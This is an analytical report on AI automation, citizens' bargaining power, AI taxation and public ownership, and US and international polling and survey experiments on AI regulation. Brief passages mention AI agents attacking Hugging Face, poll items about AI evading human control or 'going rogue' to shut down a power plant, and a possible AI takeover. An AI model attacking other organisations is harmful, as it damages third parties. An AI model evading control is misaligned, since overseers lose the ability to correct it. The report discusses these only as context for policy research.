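Redistribution would protect people's incomes but could make the political problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on state payments have no taxes to withhold, and the state can stop paying them. In the bargaining example, this lowers the citizens' outside option. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

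Both arguments depend on a long chain of incentives, and either could fail if one step is wrong. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist economic pressure, though they expect the pressure to prevail in the long run.

### Wages without leverage

Citizens can lose bargaining power even if wages do not collapse. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, modelled an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. The economy can keep growing only if more "bottleneck" work gets done, such as producing energy. It does not need more "supplementary" work, such as hospitality. Computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. People may also keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves.

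An employer would never pay a worker more than it would cost to replace her with computing. If the computing needed for an hour of her work could otherwise produce $30 of output, her wage cannot exceed $30. When all work is of the bottleneck kind, total output becomes

output = *A* × (computing power + the computing equivalent of all human work),

where *A* is the output from one unit of computing. The first term in the brackets keeps growing while the second does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Once computers supply 99 times as much as people do, labour gets 1%.

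In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much as a group. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If AI companies outbid the zone for land or energy, workers could become poorer, though Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of both. Individual workers can also lose while total wages rise, especially if a breakthrough suddenly automates the last task their skills are good for.

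Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working. In his AGI economy, a strike by every worker would reduce output only by the value of their wages, which is 1% in his example. Workers could therefore earn more than they do now and still have almost no leverage over their employers.

Nobody knows whether AI will become capable of all this work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares full automation with a future in which some essential tasks still need people. In the second case, those tasks hold back the rest of the economy, workers move into them, and labour keeps a substantial share of income in the long run. Labour's share falls to zero only if AI can perform every essential task. Partial automation would therefore leave workers with bargaining power, though perhaps mainly those whose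 jobs were hardest to automate.

### How far the comparison with oil holds

Economists and political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Many early studies compared countries that had oil with countries that did not, but the two groups may differ in many other ways. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for greater reliance on oil or minerals to make a country more autocratic.

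Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined this work in *The Big Oil Change* and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil revenue that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the comparison with AI depends on who collects the money. A government would have to tax or own AI companies on a large scale before it could rely on them for revenue as an oil state relies on oil. Until then, the companies, rather than the government, would need the public less.

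Oil money has also had very different effects in different autocracies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine quote this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that credible threats of revolt led rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt much less of a threat.

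Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country remains a stable democracy. But it had a capable civil service and decades of democracy before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Existing democracies therefore have a better chance of staying democratic than the phrase "resource curse" suggests, although Norway's government could never use oil to replace its soldiers and officials.

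Voting power does not depend on productivity. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them and politicians hesitate to cut their benefits. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond similarly to the fear of gradual disempowerment, arguing that people would keep the power to vote, elect leaders and regulate AI.

This reply refutes the claim that people who lose their wages must also lose their political power. It is less convincing about enforcement, because an election changes little unless officials, courts and security forces act on the result. Pensioners are also an imperfect test, since many have savings and working relatives. Drago and Laine themselves think escaping the curse probably requires democracy, so the remaining dispute is about how well democracy would survive once governments needed fewer people.

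### Why the argument implies bargaining early

If automation will weaken citizens' bargaining power, they should use the power they have now to win lasting gains. In the bargaining example, citizens can get 45 now but only 15 later. A generous payment this year would not increase what they can get after automation, but a right to refuse consent would keep it at 45 for as long as courts enforced that right. Irwin and colleagues similarly argue that legislatures should pass taxes on AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

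Owners, by contrast, have an incentive to delay a deal, because they expect their position without one to improve. Citizens therefore have reason to be wary of long consultations and of voluntary commitments that expire.

Workers' savings may lose their importance too. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings fund some of the investment that automation needs. "Breakaway" is the point at which income from machines and AI can finance further automation without those savings. In their model, investors who expect wages to shrink may start relying less on workers' savings while the money is still useful. Workers who hoped to influence companies through their pension funds would then have to act well before breakaway, and would also face Olson's problem of getting millions of savers to act together.

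Early rules may fit the technology badly, because society is still learning which dangers are serious. This is a reason for the public to secure a lasting right to decide, rather than fix detailed terms now. If forecasts of full automation prove wrong, the public will have lost little by gaining that right, unless it uses it carelessly.

### Token taxes and public ownership

Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and developers usually charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues define a token tax as a surcharge on the use of a model, collected at the point of sale. At 10%, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. Cloud providers would check the company's token counts, and the revenue would go to the country where the customer used the model.

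Several Americans have suggested versions of this tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists a 10% surcharge proposed by Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo, with the proceeds reserved for displaced workers, and a 3% levy on revenue from model usage that Amodei floated. The businessman Mark Cuban suggested a fixed charge per token instead. Dave Friedman objected that a token does not measure value or work, and that developers can change how they count tokens. He also argued that prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge would soon be either crushing or negligible, and warned that taxing domestic providers would favour foreign ones.

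Taxing a percentage of the customer's bill avoids most of the problems with counting and falling prices, and basing the tax on the customer's location could cover foreign providers too. But the tax would miss people who run models on their own machines, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for further research.

Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality at first but to become irrelevant in the long run. In their model, AI software eventually becomes so abundant that the income goes to the owners of scarcer things, such as chips and robots if automation is complete. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that AI may erode the labour and consumption taxes that governments now rely on. If autonomous AI systems came to use a growing share of resources, taxing what people consume might no longer raise enough revenue.

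Token taxes would also do little to slow AI development. Irwin and colleagues deliberately designed theirs not to, exempting AI that businesses use as an input so that the tax wouldn't discourage investment. A government that came to rely on the tax would have a financial interest in more AI use, which is close to the situation Drago and Laine fear.

The revenue could still improve safety if it paid for inspectors, as Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They add that the US Congress can pass taxes by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while other laws often need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster. But the same procedure would make an AI tax easier to repeal.

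Public ownership could last longer. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund through a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on company stock. President Trump said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to Prospect.

In principle, a tax on capital that funded equal payments to everyone could give people the same incomes as equal ownership. But Growiec and colleagues note that private owners would have reason to hide profits, move capital abroad and lobby against raising the payments as the economy grew. If every citizen held a stake instead, the payments would rise with the value of capital. But ownership would become concentrated again if people could sell their stakes.

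In the bargaining example, suppose a public stake gives citizens 20 of the 80 units that owners could secure alone. The owners' outside option falls to 60 and the citizens' rises to 30, so citizens get 35 instead of 15. Their share rises by the full value of the stake because they would receive its income even if talks failed.

This assumes that the government continues to honour the stake. Even a democratic government can cut a popular dividend if the law allows it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year.

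A public stake in AI companies would also not necessarily make them more careful. It would affect training only if it carried votes or some other control, and citizens who depend on AI dividends may prefer faster growth. Growiec and colleagues' analysis of these policies assumes that humanity avoids an AI takeover. If AI systems stopped respecting human property rights, the public's shares would be worthless, so a share of the profits is no substitute for safety.

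*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a closer substitute for the power to strike. The state would give each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. If training a frontier model required enough of these keys, citizens could slow it directly by withholding them. However, people who needed money might lease their keys to whoever paid most, companies might find computing power abroad, and a large refusal would require the coordination that Olson thought large groups usually lack. The keys would also work only as long as the state and whoever controlled the chips honored them.

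## Polls: what the public wants and how much it weighs in their vote

Citizens can use their bargaining power to slow AI or make it safer only if enough of them want to. In 2026 most American voters told pollsters they wanted AI regulated, but far fewer counted AI among the issues that mattered most to their vote. Support for regulation is therefore different from salience, which is how much an issue weighs in people's votes and actions.

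### What voters say they want

In one of the year's better-sampled polls, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm interviewed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News on 15–18 May, choosing them at random from a national voter file. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% promoting innovation.

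In April the survey company Verasight polled 2,840 registered voters. *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 57% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, 34% wanted some regulation and 9% wanted very little. Support for significant regulation was 59% among people who had voted in the 2024 general election, 50% among those who had not, and 71% among people who had voted in a primary. Polls of all adults may therefore understate the demand for regulation among the people politicians most need to please.

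The most detailed questions about advanced AI come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, a US think tank that favours government action on AI risks, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels on 10–11 June and had them choose between pairs of policies:

- Mandatory safety and security standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- The same standards beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%.
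- The ban, which would last until research proved such systems safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The remaining voters were unsure. As a group, voters put standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Only about a fifth chose a halt to more powerful AI over safety rules, so these answers show much more demand for safety conditions than for slower training. But most preferred a ban to no rules, so a developer that blocks moderate rules cannot assume that the public would rather leave it unregulated.

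In the same survey, 82% of respondents agreed with the statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which sounds closer to support for a ban. The two results are compatible, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, and mandatory standards could include proof of control. People also tend to agree with survey statements whatever the subject, so the choice between standards and a ban is probably a better guide to what voters want done about the pace of AI development.

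Age divides Americans on these questions more than party does. In the Fox News poll, 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over, while Democrats and Republicans were only six points apart. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, half of voters under 35 preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters, though each age group contained only a few hundred people.

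Few voters in either party wanted preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In the institute's poll, 16% would bar states from regulating AI, half would let states regulate it until Congress passed its own rules, and another 20% would let states continue indefinitely.

### How wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the size of the majority depends on the question. It asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support was lowest, at 59%, when the question was about testing the most capable models for national-security risks, and highest, at 78%, when voters chose between mandatory standards and no regulation. The standards would prevent AI from evading human control or being used to create bioweapons, while the no-regulation option made users solely responsible for illegal activity. Mentioning bioweapons in one option probably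 made voters less likely to choose the other.

The alternative offered matters as much. In the same survey, support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when voters could instead have one that ran its AI under safety rules.

Polls differ especially on who the public thinks should be in charge. The institute found that voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But when Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43% said the companies developing it, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. When Fox News let people assign responsibility to more than one body, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of it and 51% said the federal government should.

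A voter could consistently give all these answers if she thought AI companies should make their products safe under government rules, as carmakers do. But a lobbyist could still quote Verasight's 43% in favour of self-regulation, and a campaigner could quote the institute's 62% against it.

Polls on international agreements, which Amodei's plan for pacing AI requires, have the same problem. The institute found 55% in favour of coordinating with allies on standards and 26% against. When Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, they split 51% to 49%. Neither result shows how many would accept an agreement with a rival such as China.

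*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled on 3–7 April preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Opponents of strict rules often argue that they would hand that lead to China. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more of them favoured it than opposed it. The poll was conducted by Change Research, which works largely for Democratic and progressive clients.

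These voters did care about competition. In a March 2025 poll by the same firm, a majority wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development. The April question also described losing the lead only as a possibility, so anyone who thought it unlikely could choose stricter rules without feeling they were giving up much.

A September poll by Quinnipiac University comes closest to measuring opinion on the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that 86% of the 1,202 adults surveyed supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. But someone who already wants AI to slow down would see the delay as a benefit.

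Sponsors can influence a poll through their choice of questions even if they sample fairly. The AI Policy Institute reports that when YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 with identical wording, the results were similar. This offers some reassurance about the institute's panel, but repeating the same wording cannot reveal bias in it. Fox News and Verasight, neither of which campaigns for AI regulation, also found large majorities, which is more reassuring. The direction of American opinion is therefore much clearer than the exact level of support for any policy.

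### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries and found that about half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 34% in the median country and 16% in South Korea.

Support for regulation doesn't depend on this level of worry. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people for *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025). 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Both questions concern AI that people already use, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the British public wants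 developers to train new models more slowly.

### How much AI weighs in the vote

Before the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026, three pollsters asked people to rate the importance of each issue on a list. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy. AI was very important to 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates but 34% of those who supported Republicans.

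AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, also found that AI ranked well behind the economy. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list of issues, which included the construction of data centres (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Data centres scored one point more than climate change, which ranked last of 11 topics according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

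The exit-poll figures look much higher. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC News' poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their congressional vote and another 33% called them a major factor, for a total of 56%. But in CBS News' exit poll, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and a similar share said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026).

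In other exit-poll questions, voters had to choose a single issue. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 people, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), and most said the country's top issue was the economy or the state of democracy. Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*, a Romanian report, gave the share for each.

| Poll | What people had to say about an issue | AI or data centres | Leading issues |
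|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | It is very important to their vote | AI: 44% | Economy: 84% |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | It is among the most important issues in their vote | AI: 35% | Economy: 85%; cost of living: 84% |
| Gallup, in EconoTimes and UA.News | It is extremely important to their vote | Data-centre construction: 30% | Economy and healthcare: 50% each |
| NBC News exit poll, in Nazzaro and Frazin | It was a crucial or major factor in their vote | Data centres: 56% | Cost of living and corruption: about 90% each in CBS News' exit poll |
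| AP Voter Poll, in Mediafax | It is the single most important issue facing the country | Not in the top two | Economy: about 40%; democracy: about 30% |

The difference arises mainly because voters who rate issues separately can call as many of them major as they like. Suppose 100 voters all regard the cost of living as crucial, and 56 of them also regard data centres as a major factor. If a pollster then asks each voter to choose only one issue, all 100 could choose the cost of living. Data centres would score 56% on the first question and zero on the second, even though no voter had changed their mind.

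Asking about an issue directly also brings it to mind, and people may be reluctant to say that a subject in the news does not matter to them. An open question avoids this prompt by having voters name issues without seeing a list. The result also depends on how important voters must say an issue is for their answer to count. The 23% who called data centres crucial are closer to Gallup's 30% than to the headline 56%.

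A low ranking can still understate an issue's influence. A voter who blames a data centre for her electricity bill may answer "the economy" when asked to pick one issue. Lori Lodes, president of the campaign group Climate Power, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres had "really defined affordability" for voters. She has an interest in saying so, but concerns about data centres and affordability plausibly overlap.

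It is less clear how much of the 56% reflects concern about AI itself. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the NBC News question as being about data centres, while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported a similar result for "AI data centers". In an August survey of 1,000 adults, researchers asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed local data centres. Only 13% of respondents expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry, while 28% mentioned the environment, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). People rarely list all their reasons, so more may have shared that distrust. Still, the exit poll is better evidence that voters cared where companies build data centres than that they cared how fast companies train new models.

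NBC News also found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it, NDTV Profit reported. In April, only 52% of Verasight's respondents had said that AI's harms outweighed its benefits. Opinion of AI may have worsened after the year's AI-enabled cyberattacks, but the two polls also used different questions and samples. Exit-poll figures can also shift because the earliest numbers come out before pollsters adjust them to match the final results (Edwards-Levy, 2025, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*).

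People who expect AI to harm society may not vote on the issue because they expect the harm to fall mostly on others. In Verasight's poll, 78% agreed that AI would increase unemployment. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. The issue could matter more to voters as more workers feel personally at risk.

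AI can change a close election even if it is no one's top issue nationally. If a candidate leads by 51% to 49% and 2% of voters switch from her to her opponent over AI, she loses. A poll of a thousand people would include about twenty such voters, too few to measure reliably. But most people who hold a view on AI will not switch. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

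### What people would give up

Survey respondents lose nothing by asking for stricter rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. But the institute did not specify how the switch would work, and respondents did not have to weigh it against a delayed cure for a disease or a smaller pension. Even the questions about China and slower development left out how large the loss would be and who would bear it.

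Many people who want regulation also expect to benefit from AI. In Verasight's poll, 91% wanted at least some regulation and 51% expected AI to improve their daily lives, so at least 42% held both views. They could support stricter rules and still pay for the models they want regulated. Developers would lose money only if these people cancelled their subscriptions, and legislators would lose office only if enough of them changed their votes, but a poll cannot establish how many would do either.

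## Survey experiments: how firm public preferences are and whether they lead to action

In an ordinary poll, people can say they support both safety and innovation, and they face no consequences if they don't mean it. Experiments can make them choose between the two, or give them a chance to act and count how many take it. In two large experiments on AI policy, people in most countries chose safety over innovation, but very few of those who said they would sign a petition did so.

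### Choosing between proposals

Suppose a voter prefers government-written rules that promote safety to company-written rules that promote innovation. She may care about safety or simply distrust companies, and this one choice does not show which. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by asking many people to choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so the government is no more likely to write the safety rules than the innovation rules. If people still choose safety proposals more often, safety itself must be the reason.

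Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a survey experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people from online panels in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

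Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety because in 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so respondents had to choose on other grounds. The figures imply that when a safety proposal faced an innovation proposal, it won about 61% of the time.

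In the United States the equivalent figure is about 65%, below the 80% who put the public interest ahead of innovation in the Fox News poll. The questions were different, and the experiment gave people other features to weigh. Some respondents also paid little attention. About 39% failed a check that required them to read a question to the end, and respondents chose the first proposal on the screen 56% of the time. Random ordering prevents inattention from favouring safety, but careless answers make any real preference look weaker. The results were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

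The table gives the gap for each country in percentage points. A negative number means respondents leaned the other way, and "unclear" means the gap could easily be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 (unclear) |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 (unclear) | 7 |
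| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3 (unclear) | 2 (unclear) | 5 |
| China | 1 (unclear) | 10 | −4 |

The preference for safety is therefore strong in the richer democracies and uncertain in India and China. In India, the uncertainty is partly because few people with little education took part, so the researchers counted some respondents up to 17 times to make up for those missing. Without this weighting, the preference is statistically significant in both countries, though still small in China.

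Any agreement to slow AI development would need both the United States and China, but American respondents were indifferent between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. A government that refused to negotiate would therefore not obviously be defying its public, although neither result shows that people would oppose a particular treaty.

People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made little difference. Demand for safety may therefore grow after a frightening incident. Lundgren and Tallberg completed their survey seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it could not measure any response to that attack. But people who already want strict rules may be more likely to describe AI as risky, so the link does not prove that an incident would change anyone's preferences.

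The experiment is better evidence about how people want AI used than about how fast they want it developed. Someone worried about facial recognition or autonomous weapons could choose safety every time without wanting a developer to delay training a model. The experiment also stated no downside to choosing safety, such as higher prices or a later cure. On average, respondents rated even the innovation proposals above the midpoint between opposition and support, so many who chose safety would probably have accepted the alternative.

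### "Elite" respondents

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents with 6,446 others. The elite respondents all had a high level of education, a high income for their country and a managerial or professional job, while the others had none of these. The preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller in the elite group.

A dentist or a sales director could qualify as elite under this definition, and the group made up 11% of the sample. Few of its members are likely to have any say over how a frontier developer trains its models. Their preference for government rules over company rules was also 8.6 points stronger than that of other respondents. The result is weak evidence about what AI executives, investors or senior officials want.

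Even the gap between the two groups may partly reflect nationality. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample but only 13% of the American one. If the elite group contained many Indians, it would show a weaker preference for safety partly because Indians in general did. The researchers had not planned this comparison before collecting the data, so it is more tentative than their main results.

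If the gap is real, it conflicts with Jones's model, in which richer people have less reason to take risks for growth. Well-paid professionals may expect AI to help their careers, or they may think it is less dangerous.

### From saying to signing

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 and gave respondents a chance to act on their opinions. Among those who had read no political message, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI.

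The researchers then offered three petitions, which asked politicians to promote the technology, protect workers from it, or do both. Almost 43% of the full sample said they would sign one. At the end of the survey, a link took them to the real petition on Change.org, where 320 people signed, about 3% of the sample or one in fifteen of those who had said they would.

Some respondents probably never meant to sign. Others may have lost interest before they reached the link, because the polling company would not let the researchers put it next to the question. Some may also have been reluctant to sign publicly after answering an anonymous survey. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also didn't include a petition on another subject, so it can't show whether people are less willing to act on AI than on, say, rents or hospital waiting times.

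Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the whole US population would produce 6.8 million signatures. But a campaign would have to put the petition in front of every adult and hold their attention as well as a paid survey does to get that many.

The petition to protect workers received 36% of the signatures, the one to promote the technology 12%, and the one to do both 52%. Only about 1% of all respondents therefore signed the petition for protection alone. Even that petition was about jobs and wages and did not mention safety tests or slower development.

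A petition is also a weak bargaining tool, because the people who sign it withhold nothing from AI companies. It can help if officials take the signatures as a warning that they could lose votes. But an official who knew that only one in fifteen people willing to sign had done so might reasonably doubt that many of them would change their vote.

### Whether political messages discourage action

Before answering the policy questions, about 70% of respondents read one of three short speeches by an invented politician. The optimistic speech promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one described the future as uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. The table compares each group with people who read no speech.

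| Speech | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +0.8 points (unclear) |

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, only the optimistic and balanced speeches made people less willing to sign, so their conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation is too broad. A campaigner for stricter rules would be more likely to give the pessimistic speech, which increased support for intervention but had no clear effect on signing.

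The evidence also covers only what people said they would do. The researchers could not trace signatures on Change.org back to the speeches, so they do not know whether any speech reduced actual signing. In the United States, the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered stated willingness by about 5 points. In Germany and Italy the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance, although the differences between countries were not statistically significant either.

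Much of the drop came from people who had not expressed a clear view of AI's effect on jobs. A speech that reassured them, or told them that nobody knew what would happen, may have left them with less reason to sign. Among respondents over 65, by contrast, the pessimistic speech increased willingness to sign by 6.7 points. This result could be due to chance because the researchers tested many groups, but it would matter to a campaign because older people vote at high rates.

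The speeches tended to weaken existing beliefs. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, while the pessimistic speech made optimists more worried about jobs. Neither change seems to have lasted. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no difference in policy preferences between those who had read different speeches. A single message from a campaigner or the industry is therefore unlikely to shift opinion for long, but the experiment did not test the effect of years of repetition.

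### A result from 2024 in the conditions of 2026

Automation and AI hardly appeared in the latest programmes of the main parties in the three countries, or in their leaders' Facebook posts. Battiston and colleagues suggested that this was because politicians had little to gain from an issue on which the public held moderate views and nobody could yet identify the winners and losers.

That silence had ended in the United States by August 2026, when candidates of both main parties were paying for advertisements against data centres. The researchers may still have been right about the issue they tested, the effect of AI on jobs. Data centres gave politicians something more definite to oppose, because each one is in a known place and has neighbours who can blame it for noise or higher electricity bills.

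The effects of the speeches may be quite different now. In 2024, 29% of respondents gave no view on what AI would do to jobs, and people like them accounted for much of the drop in willingness to sign. After two more years of news about AI, more people probably have a view. But a more worried public might respond more strongly to a pessimistic speech.

The gap between what people say in surveys and whether they sign petitions is more likely to persist, because its probable causes, such as inconvenience and reluctance to act in public, have little to do with AI. Its size could still change, since a voter whose electricity bill has doubled has a stronger reason to follow a link to a petition than someone answering a general question about automation.

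### When the threat is to one's own job

Battiston's speeches described AI's effects on the whole economy. In *What If You See It?* (2025), Anelli, Colantone and colleagues instead showed workers videos of AI performing the most common core task in their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for restrictions such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A threat from AI may therefore change people's views on restraining the technology without changing their views on welfare.

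A worker who has watched AI do her job may not accept a larger unemployment benefit as a substitute for rules on its use. That would weaken the argument that governments should compensate workers and let automation continue. But she could support an automation tax, which mainly concerns deployment, without wanting laboratories to stop training better models.

Voters' personal exposure to automation or AI may be less useful to politicians than it appears. According to Battiston and colleagues' summary of *Who Can Assert Ownership over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024), candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was something like companies moving jobs abroad. One possible reason is that voters can blame a foreign competitor when jobs move abroad, whereas many use and like the technology that may replace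 them.

### Candidates' positions on AI

A newer experiment asked about candidates' positions on AI law. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had publicly warned against preemption. They told each respondent that the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions, and asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Random assignment determined both the party and the position:

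- Making AI companies liable for harms to children helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own party's voters.
- Limiting state regulation of AI hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Donald Trump had done best in 2024. Voters of both parties there reacted against it.
- Faster permits for power generation to supply data centres put off Democratic voters. Republicans were more divided.

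The second result gives a Republican from a safe seat some reason to vote against preemption, since he may fear a primary challenger more than a Democratic opponent. But the experiment did not cover party primaries. In strongly Democratic states, Republican voters favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption, which contradicts Toscano and Stone's statement that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials".

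Toscano and Stone take the percentage of people who say a position would make them more likely to support a candidate and subtract the percentage who say less likely. If 30% say more likely and 20% say less likely, the candidate scores +10. But she would lose votes if the 30% were already going to vote for her and half of the 20% had planned to vote for her but stayed home instead. Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about switching their votes "with a grain of salt".

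Respondents also learned only one thing about each candidate besides the party. In a real election they would also know her views on issues such as the economy and abortion, and could compare her with an opponent. A conjoint experiment could vary these too, and estimate how much a candidate's position on AI would raise or lower her support when respondents also weigh other issues.

Legal liability could make developers more careful by making them bear more of the losses they cause. In the same survey, 69% supported major penalties for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. But the candidates in the experiment proposed liability only for harms to children, and a company could reduce those harms by restricting who uses its chatbots. None of the candidates' positions would have required a developer to train a model more slowly or test it before release.

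## Statistical studies: whose preferences become policy

Voters who want stricter AI rules will have little influence if officials mainly follow richer people or business. Political scientists have tested whether officials do this by comparing old polls with what governments later did. In the best-known study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that average Americans had almost no independent influence on national policy. Later analyses of the same data suggest that this conclusion was too strong.

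### How Gilens and Page measured influence

Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in policy. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who are richer than 90% of the population. They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups and combined them into one number:

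alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1).

A group that was only somewhat in favour or against counted as half a group. The logarithm makes each additional group on the same side matter less than the one before.

Gilens and Page then used regression, which estimates how closely the outcome followed one measure with the others held fixed. A coefficient of zero would mean the measure did not help predict what the government did.

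| Measure | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient when considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income support | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| High-income support | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest-group alignment | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The 0.03 figure is the "near-zero" influence that made the study famous. Among proposals with the same support from affluent people and interest groups, those that middle-income people liked were hardly more likely to pass than those they disliked.

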